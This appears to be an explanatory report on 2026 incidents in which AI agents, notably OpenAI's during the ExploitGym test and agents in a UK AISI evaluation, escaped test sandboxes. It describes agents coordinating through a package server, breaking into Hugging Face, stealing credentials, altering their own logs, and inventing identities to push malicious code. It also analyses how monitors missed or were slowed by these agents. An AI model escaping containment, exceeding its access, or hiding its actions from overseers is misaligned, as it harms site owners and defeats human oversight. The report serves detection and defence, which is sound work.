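Similar tactics are also weaker evidence of an agent's origin than they first appeared. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of cases, includes one from October 2026 in which models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI tried to get past website restrictions while taking public benchmarks. If several companies' models do this, an agent that probes a website for obscure data might belong to any of them. This supports the researchers' caution about the Canadian archive, where most of their evidence was tactics and timing.

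| Activity | Main evidence about who ran the agents | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on Data USA and the Australian health institute | Targets, tactics and timing shared with the wiki agents | Linked to OpenAI's agents |
| Scans of UNCTAD's statistics | Shared network addresses, matching web addresses and labels | Highly likely to be OpenAI |
| Requests to the Canadian archive | Tactics and timing similar to those of OpenAI's agents | No confident attribution |
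| Questions about places in China | Code running on Tencent's cloud | Consistent with Tencent's own model infrastructure |
| Searches of historical newspapers through urlquery.net | No clear link to a company | Model and operator unknown |

OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki case supports several of the other attributions. Without it, investigators could still have shown that the same agents were active on many sites, but would have had much less evidence of whose they were.

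### What the public records missed

The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public records of the suspected OpenAI agents. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the company found 55 websites from which agents had taken data between March and 20 September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data were public. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating, and that much of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks" using publicly available information. No outside experts had confirmed Asymmetric's findings when Smalley wrote.

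*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) is the company's own account. It reports that agents looked for exposed configuration files and a backup copy of a program on Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data website. Intruders look for such files because they can contain information that the owner didn't mean to publish. The investigators found no sign that these attempts worked, but they found that agents had reached several pre-production systems, which organisations use to test a website before releasing it. Some of these systems returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know.

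They also warn that some of the agents' methods left records that are now erased or inaccessible. Public information alone therefore can't rule out that the agents accessed sensitive data. Smalley's article goes further and describes the agents as using tactics to erase their records, but one of Asymmetric's founders told the Financial Times only that the agents might have been deliberately covering their tracks. Missing records don't show that the agents meant to hide anything, because many free web services delete data after a while, and an agent could have chosen one because it worked.

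The Australian case suggests that public records can miss a great deal. In New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to the transcript in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). Albanese said the site held non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending, and that the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. The evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the agency's network. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security and intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*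 (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems might also have been affected.

OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Compton (2026) reports that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records, and that it notified Australian officials after discovering the activity (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). According to Smalley, OpenAI learned of the breach in mid-August but did not make it public until Albanese did. Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologised to the Australian government the following Monday.

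Transluce also published its study of urlquery.net on 23 September. The study described attempts to break into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which runs different systems from the Medicare portal, and found no sign that they had succeeded. Cable and colleagues think their case probably overlaps with the one that Albanese described. If so, outsiders could see that agents had sought Australian health statistics and tried to break in, but it took information from OpenAI or the government to establish that an agent had opened non-public files.

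Public records contain only the requests that pass through a service that publishes them. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of an agent's requests does so, regardless of what the request does. Someone reading the records would still notice an agent that sent hundreds of requests, but would have a 90% chance of missing a single request that opened a non-public file. The records are therefore much better at revealing a long search than a brief breach, and finding no successful attack in them is only weak evidence that none occurred.

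### What does a probe prove about intent?

An agent attempted an SQL injection at the Education Department to make the database return more than it should. It was probably trying to answer a question about school counsellors, since the other 200,000 requests indicate that the agents wanted a school statistic. An analyst who saw only the injection attempt would probably record an attack, and would be right to, but none of these requests shows that anybody wanted to harm the department.

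In 2026, Truffle Security, a company that finds leaked passwords and keys, set up mock websites for 30 companies and gave AI models ordinary research tasks on them. Nobody asked the models to hack anything, but models still exploited a weakness in a site to get the information they had been sent for. The logs of such a session would contain a genuine attack, even though the person who gave the instructions had no hostile aim. Because the company built the sites for the test, the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so on real websites.

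If ordinary agents sometimes probe, a probe is weaker evidence of a hostile operator than it used to be. Suppose that one session in 10,000 belongs to an operator who is planning an intrusion, and that 90% of those sessions include a probe. If only one in a million harmless sessions includes a probe, the odds that a session with a probe is hostile are about 90 to 1. The odds fall to about 1 to 111 if one in a hundred harmless sessions does. These numbers are invented, but the real odds also depend heavily on how often harmless agents probe, which nobody has measured on the open web.

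The surrounding requests can help. At the Canadian archive, the other 886 requests were ordinary queries, which makes a search for old divorce records the most likely explanation for all 899. But an intruder could also send ordinary queries, either out of interest in the data or to make the probes less conspicuous. The context would be more convincing if it included a task that the operator had no reason to invent, such as one that matches an existing benchmark question.

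The order of events is also some evidence of the agents' purpose. In the three cases from urlquery.net, agents turned to security flaws after ordinary retrieval had failed. An intruder who wanted access for its own sake would have less reason to try ordinary retrieval first. The unusual state codes just before the injection at the Education Department are harder to interpret. A programmer might enter a negative number or leave a field empty to learn how a form handles mistakes, and an attacker might do the same to find a weak point. The agents may not have had a settled purpose of either kind.

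The wiki posts give more direct evidence of what the agents were trying to do, because agents explained methods to each other and reported whether they had worked. The backup page also shows that at least one agent knew somebody was deleting its material and acted to preserve it, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the site's rules. This isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted the agents to behave this way, since the company had tried to prevent them from writing to the web at all.

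At first, the operator's intent matters less to a website's owner than what the probe could have reached, because a successful injection would expose the same records whether it came from a thief or from an agent taking a test. Intent matters more when the owner decides whom to contact and what to expect next. A research agent will probably stop once it has its answer or runs out of time, and its developer can change how it behaves. To tell which kind of visitor it was, the owner would need the agent's instructions and reasoning, which only OpenAI has for the agents on the wiki.

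## Why were some agent intrusions noticed quickly and others after weeks?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by agents that OpenAI was testing. It noticed within days, before OpenAI did, but couldn't tell whose agents they were. OpenAI realised they were its own on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, although the company that runs an agent seems best placed to notice a break-in because it can read the agent's instructions and often its reasoning.

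The detection delay is the time between the first observable trace and someone recognising what it means. It depends partly on where the observer looks. Inward monitoring means looking for intruders in an organisation's own systems. Outward monitoring means watching what its machines, and any agents running on them, send to the outside. The Hugging Face intrusion has two rows in the table because Hugging Face could have noticed it by looking inward and OpenAI by looking outward.

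| Incident | First observable trace | What raised the alarm | Who saw it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, victim's side | Blocked attempts, then entry on 11 July 2026 | Several weak security signals in combination | Hugging Face | Less than two and a half days from entry |
| Hugging Face intrusion, operator's side | Agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026 | An alert on 19 July about a different attack, then matching credentials | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 12 days |
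| UK AI Security Institute's test | Unauthorised actions from 25 July 2026 | Data leaving through an anonymity network | The institute's security team | Three days or so |
| Irregular's test | Attack on a real website, date not stated | Not stated | Irregular | Unknown |
| Alibaba's ROME training | Forbidden connections from training servers, date not stated | Firewall alerts | Alibaba | Unknown, but the alerts recurred over several runs |
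| Espionage campaign using Claude | Attackers' requests to Claude, start date not stated | Sustained suspicious activity, noticed in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, the model's provider | Unknown |

Only the first three rows have enough dates to calculate a delay, and those dates come mostly from organisations describing their own incidents. Intrusions that nobody noticed can't appear in the table, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it usually is.

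### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that they broke in to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 Universal Time on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives the daily counts.

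| Date | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading through them |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Exploring the internal network and source code |
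| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out and cleaning up |

These figures cover the whole campaign, not what Hugging Face's security tools recorded at the time. More than a quarter of the actions came before 11 July, when the agents first got in. Much of the record comes from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own.

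Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the correlation of separate signals with exposing the compromise. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that the reconnaissance had appeared as low-confidence probes, each too weak for anyone to escalate. Such probes can still add up to strong evidence, as failed connections do in the sequential test. If an intruder were twice as likely as an ordinary user to send each of twenty independent probes, together they would multiply the odds of an intrusion by about a million, although repeats of the same attempt would count for less.

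The combined warning then took too long to reach people. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system connected the signals but underestimated how serious they were, so it didn't alert the on-call staff in time. noze, using the same timeline, reports that the system failed to connect the signals. Hugging Face's statement fits ZenML's version better. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". About two-thirds of the recovered actions fell on a weekend, and the phrase "any day of the week" suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

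Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, less than two and a half days after they first extracted data from its systems. By then, the agents had done most of what they came to do. They had gone from running code on a single machine to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours, and had kept some of that control for more than a day.

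*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Security systems often log a blocked attempt as routine because the defence worked. But an agent can keep trying with little effort until something succeeds, so a rising number of failures is a warning even when each failure did no harm. The 2004 scan detector also used failed attempts as evidence.

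Hugging Face was more pessimistic about the failures, writing that "the successful path was hidden inside the noise" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). Kaspersky treats the noise as both a clue and camouflage, which seems right because thousands of failures make it easier to notice an intruder but harder to find the few actions that worked.

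The responders also found signs that the intruder was an AI agent. Elastic, a security software company, lists several. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and revealed its aim by using terms from the benchmark in its searches. The responders couldn't identify the operator from these signs. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model the attacker had used, or whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or running an open-weight one.

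The evidence was hard to analyse. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. The agents had also encoded much of their data. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that investigators recovered after decoding the data.

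### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a server that fetched software packages for them. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says agents also used this server as a message board and exploited flaws in it to get online. They first reached the internet this way on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

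OpenAI's monitoring then raised three alerts before the company knew about its role at Hugging Face.

| Alert | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a scan inside the research network | Agents taking ExploitGym were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July: the package server had become unavailable | Someone had gained administrator access to it | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
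| 19 July: unusual requests involving the server's access rights | Agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |

On 27 June the responders identified the agents and understood much of what they were doing. OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders let the test continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a scan is little evidence that an agent will leave the permitted area. Companies face a similar problem when harmless coding agents set off rules meant for intruders.

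The agents triggered the 5 July alert by overloading the server. The response was much stronger this time, but it dealt mainly with the server's weaknesses. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Agents were back on the internet through a different flaw at 00:06 on 8 July, within a day or so of the tests resuming.

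Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The 12-day delay in the first table starts with the internet access on 8 July. It would be nearly eight weeks if counted from 26 May, but the May activity came from other runs and was a warning of the later intrusion rather than part of it.

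Even after the last alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, the agents had several hours to act. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. An operator that relies on people to interpret each alert may need a quicker way to pause an agent while they do so.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

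OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face after a 19 July alert about a second attack, on OpenAI's own systems, rather than by tracing the first attack back to its network. The company says the second attack played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. Without it, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to connect its agents with the first.

OpenAI had already written to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. The enquiry was too general to reveal OpenAI's connection to the intrusion.

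On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files from an outside storage account the agents had been using. They found credentials for Hugging Face and contacted the company so it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

The shared credentials were much better evidence than the similar timing of the two incidents. Many organisations might be investigating an AI agent in the same week, but two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to hold the same private credentials. The server name pointed directly to OpenAI, but Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July didn't mention it. If Hugging Face had already found the name by then and shared it, OpenAI could have searched its own records four days earlier.

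Monitoring outgoing traffic might have shortened the delay further. A simple rule against direct internet access would not have been enough, because the agents' requests went out through the package server, which was meant to contact other sites. A monitor at the edge of the network would have had to check whether each destination made sense for that server. The first site the agents are known to have reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which a package server has little obvious reason to visit.

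Identifying the agent responsible would have been harder because, before the July rebuild, many research workloads shared one set of credentials for the server. The account name in a log could therefore stand for many agents. A website has the same problem when many visitors share a network address. Separate credentials would have made it easier for OpenAI to trace a suspicious request to a particular test.

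Some of the agents' earlier activity would have looked ordinary to Hugging Face as well. OpenAI found that on 13 and 26 May, agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. It has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. Using a valid token produces few failed attempts, so a detector that counts failures would probably miss it. A check for tokens used from unexpected places would be more likely to catch it, and ZenML reports that Hugging Face has since added one.

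### Two tests that reached the real internet

The delay was shorter at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 25 July it began an evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking.

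On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines. Responders at OpenAI had needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests.

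AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

Tor hides the sender from the destination site, but it doesn't hide the use of Tor from the sender's own network. On a research system, such traffic is probably rare enough to stand out. AISI had allowed the agents to download tools from the internet, so an alert for every outgoing connection would have been useless. It needed alerts for activity that legitimate work rarely produces.

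AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, so it depended on an agent doing something conspicuous. Its general security monitoring detected the transfers after they had happened, and staff found the other unauthorised actions only by searching the transcripts. If the same agent had used ordinary connections, it might have continued until someone read its transcript or a stranger complained. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block unauthorised actions during a test.

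Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, meant to keep its agents offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The name of a fictional target in one exercise happened to match a real website. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there.

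Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI's account omits when the attack happened and how Irregular noticed it, so the delay could have been hours or months. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement from Irregular that refers to "a few interactions" in which some models took offensive action in the real world. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models.

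In principle, outgoing traffic should have been easier to interpret at Irregular than at AISI, because Irregular's environment was supposed to be offline. Any internet connection from such an environment is a sign of an error or an escape, just as any visit to a honeypot is suspect. But someone has to check the actual traffic, and an operator that trusts its configuration may not look for connections it believes are impossible.

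OpenAI learned of both incidents from the testers. AISI told it on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. A provider can therefore be among the last to find out that its own model has misbehaved. In these tests, the tester rather than the provider controlled the environment in which the agents acted, and at AISI the developers' usual filters were off.

### Two earlier cases

Alibaba's researchers described a similar discovery in *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on ROME, a language model they trained to work as an agent. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

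The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred in several training runs, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with times when the model was using tools and running code. Its tasks had not called for that traffic.

The firewall sent an alert promptly but couldn't identify an agent as the source. The researchers learned that an agent was responsible by combining a record of the servers' outgoing traffic with a record of what the model was doing at the time. The paper shows that an operator can notice an agent's outgoing traffic before knowing that an agent is causing it, but it doesn't give the dates needed to calculate how long the identification took.

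In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had detected suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days establishing the extent of the campaign, closing accounts and notifying the affected organisations.

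Each victim could see only the activity on its own systems, while Anthropic, as the model's provider, received requests about all of the targets through the attackers' accounts, along with the attackers' instructions. The instructions didn't make the attack obvious, because the attackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic says that the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained.

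The report doesn't give the campaign's start date, so it can't show whether a model provider notices such activity sooner than a victim would. A provider also couldn't have helped if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Hugging Face had to consider that possibility in July, when it didn't yet know who was attacking it.

### Missing, unread or split records?

Missing records explain little of the delay in the cases with known dates. OpenAI later reconstructed its agents' activity to the minute, beginning with a file that one of them wrote to the package server on 20 April. AISI had the transcripts of its runs. Hugging Face had to retrieve the logs from the agents' outside base, but its own systems had already produced enough signals to reveal an intrusion. The agents' posts on the German wiki had been public for months before outsiders recognised them.

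Records can also be wrong because agents can alter them. In the Hugging Face case, agents changed small parts of some of their own logs, including about 7% of the transcripts evaluated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on the logs its monitors use, but records kept outside an agent's reach still matter.

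Unread records better explain the AISI case. An automated check of the transcripts during the runs might have found the agent's invented identities before the Tor alert. The explanation also fits the blocked attempts at Hugging Face and the combined warning that didn't reach the on-call staff promptly.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June needs a different explanation. People read the alert, investigated it and correctly linked it to the agents, but they didn't think it justified stopping the test. More logs or a louder alarm might not have changed their minds. They would have needed a clear rule about which actions a hacking test permits, or a better understanding of what agents could do once they started cooperating.

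The third explanation, that the relevant records were split between organisations, best accounts for the delay in attribution. Hugging Face recognised an intrusion by 13 July but didn't learn who had run the agents until 20 July. OpenAI knew which agents it was running but not that they had broken into Hugging Face. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing credentials.

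For OpenAI, though, the split between companies explains only part of the delay. More than 11 of the 12 days passed before the alert on 19 July. Once OpenAI was investigating that alert, it made the connection in about a day. Better communication with Hugging Face could have saved several days but could not have prevented the break-in, because Hugging Face had nothing to report until the agents were already trying to get in.

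Information was also split between teams at OpenAI. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders knew about it on 27 June. But when the leaders of incident response dealt with the compromised server in early July, they did not know that the board existed or that it was important. If they had, they might have treated the outage as part of a pattern of agents escaping their restrictions, rather than mainly as a flaw in one piece of software.

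The same division appears on a smaller scale in the AISI case. The open-source maintainer saw the suspicious code, and a member of the public opened it in a protected environment because they thought it might be malicious, but neither had an obvious way to discover that a government test was behind it. AISI had a record of the source in the agent's transcript, but was not reading it at the time and had not noticed the harm.

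### Monitoring what agents send out

OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations. It is also adding several independent kinds of detection, including checks for unusual amounts of data and tripwires based on deception, possibly honey-tokens such as fake credentials. SANS recommends such decoys because agents cannot easily tell them from real credentials and systems.

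OpenAI is also expanding its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system examines a model's written reasoning along with its actions. Such a monitor might identify an agent's plan before the agent sends anything to another organisation. OpenAI says that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after studying the incident. The company doesn't give the system's false alarm rate, which would determine whether staff could investigate every alert from a large training run.

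One way to reduce the burden is to watch the riskiest tests more closely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An operator could treat repeated failure on a task as a reason to examine an agent's requests more carefully, though it would still have to watch the other tasks.

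Faster detection also requires somebody with the authority to act. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have shortened the response on 19 July, but it might not have stopped the test on 27 June, when the responders understood much of the activity and judged it acceptable. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a restriction and unauthorised coordination between agents.

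## How much does an agent's ability to go unnoticed add to the risk?

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts limits how long an agent can continue after somebody has noticed it, but stealth lengthens the time before anyone notices. Harm often depends on how long an activity lasts, so the quieter of two equally skilled agents can do more damage.

### From detection delay to harm

Suppose an agent has broken into a company's network and copies four confidential files an hour, and that staff cut it off as soon as they notice it. If they notice after three hours, they lose 12 files. If they notice after three days, they lose 288, or 24 times as many, to an agent that is no more skilled. In general, if the agent takes *r* harmful actions an hour, the detection delay is *d* hours and staff need another *s* hours to stop it,

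harmful actions = *r* × (*d* + *s*)

Skill mainly raises *r*, the rate of harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that AI lets attackers work faster, against more of a target's systems and with fewer resources. Because the rate multiplies the delay, stealth adds more risk the faster an agent can do harm, and none if it can't do any.

Stopping an agent sometimes takes longer than detecting it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the evaluation group METR, links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If such an agent copied four files an hour, it would copy about one before the alert and ten after it, so earlier detection would save one file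 at most.

The formula also leaves out the time intruders spend looking around before they do any damage. Suppose the agent probes the network for ten hours before it starts copying files. Staff would then lose nothing if they noticed it after three hours, but would still lose 248 files if they took three days. Noise is therefore most useful to defenders during reconnaissance, when noticing the agent can prevent the harm altogether.

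Harm rarely accumulates at a constant rate. An agent that copies a whole database in its first hour gains little from staying hidden for another day, but one that spreads from machine to machine may do more damage on the second day than on the first. The statistical limits on hidden activity suggest that an agent may also have to work slowly to stay hidden. If it works at half the rate and goes undetected for twice as long, it does about the same total harm.

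### Is noise a safety margin?

Frequent probing and repeated failures give defenders many chances to notice an agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in early 2026 that attacks by AI set off noticeable alerts and were relatively easy to detect, according to a summary in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. Rein thinks current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs, which made them easier to catch.

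AISI's alert in July gives this view some support. The agent had run into restrictions on GitHub and started using Tor to get past them, and the Tor traffic set off the alert.

But the alert came three days after the unauthorised actions began, and a human maintainer, not the alert, kept the malicious code out of the project. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. If the maintainer had accepted the code on the first day, other people could have downloaded it before the alert on the fourth.

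Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they leave out the ones nobody noticed. Controlled tests could avoid this problem by recording every alert an agent sets off, including alerts from successful attempts.

### What a hacking score leaves out

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole intrusion on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and an agent's score depends on which milestones it reaches.

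AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI later reported that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts.

The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert, so the score measures how far an agent gets when nobody responds. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

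Even a small chance of being caught at each step would make a large difference over 32 steps. If a model always completed the range when it was undefended, but each step on a monitored network had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alert that ended the attempt, the model would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step it would finish 72% of the time, and with a 10% chance only 3%. A model with a perfect score on the undefended range could therefore pose a serious threat to a monitored company or a fairly small one, depending on its chance of being caught at each step, which the test doesn't measure.

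Counting the alerts afterwards would not fully solve this. A model that loses nothing by setting off alerts has no reason to avoid them, so it may set off more on the range than it would if an alert could end the attempt. To measure stealth, testers would have to tell the model that detection matters and test it against a defender that responds.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised older hacking tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described a way to build ranges with defensive tools. The ranges in AISI's 2026 reports still lacked defensive tools, but AISI plans to include active monitoring and real-time incident response in future ranges.

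In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first alone and then against an AI defender that could repair weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had an hour to collect hidden items called flags. On the others, the researchers counted the machines it took over.

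| Simulated network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network, defended by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |
| Company network, defended by a smaller model | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines |

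The results for the networks of 6 and 30 machines come from the most effective defensive strategy the researchers tried. The large drops suggest that scores from undefended ranges can greatly overstate what an attacker would achieve against an active defence. They don't show how much of the reduction came from noticing the attacker, because the defenders were also closing security holes, which would have affected even a completely silent attacker.

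The last row is the most informative about detection. The smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out of the system. It therefore reduced *d* in the formula without ending *s*, and the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender.

The researchers work partly for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in AI security tools and simulated networks. Estimating the effect of stealth would also require comparing a noisy attacker with a quiet one of equal skill, which they didn't do.

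### Will agents become quieter?

The NCSC did not expect the limits it described to be permanent, and agents' skills have improved quickly since then. According to the same LLM Wiki summary, the best model completed fewer than two steps of The Last Ones about 18 months before the NCSC's assessment, and by February 2026 the best model averaged 15.6. Mythos Preview averaged 22 soon afterwards.

A more skilled agent could become quieter without trying, because it would make fewer failed attempts. The 2004 scan detector, for example, needs about twice as many contacts to detect a scanner that succeeds twice as often. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that newer models complete more phases of The Last Ones for the same number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. This suggests they waste less effort, although a model can use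 tokens for thinking as well as for sending requests.

AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Part of its success came from working for longer, which would normally give an observer more to notice. Better models also attempt harder targets, where they may fail as often as earlier models did on easy ones. So a rising score doesn't show whether an agent leaves fewer traces per successful intrusion.

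An agent could also try to hide what it has done. In the AISI incident, after someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI could still reconstruct what happened from its own records. The incident is evidence that current agents sometimes try to cover up their actions, but it doesn't show that they do it well. Rein expects the problem to grow and argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

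Training could increase the risk if a model learned to avoid a monitor rather than to stop misbehaving. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built an automated monitor for them, which it modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain paused.

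Defenders will have better models as well. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, presents threat detection as one way AI could help them. Whether the margin shrinks depends on how fast detection improves compared with concealment, and scores from undefended ranges measure neither. The second possibility seems more worrying for organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, since an attacker can switch to a better model in a day.

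Open-weight models may also become quieter. AISI found that they trailed the best models by six to ten months in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed in tests covering progress up to February 2026. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will match the more recent advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, people could soon run a quiet agent without any provider being able to read their instructions.

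### Warnings that nobody can use

An agent's noise protects people only if someone examines it and can tell from it whether the agent is harmful. Harmless coding agents already set off rules written to detect intruders, and ordinary automated traffic is common. TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots* cites an estimate by the security company Imperva that bots account for 53% of internet traffic. A hostile agent can therefore make a lot of noise without standing out.

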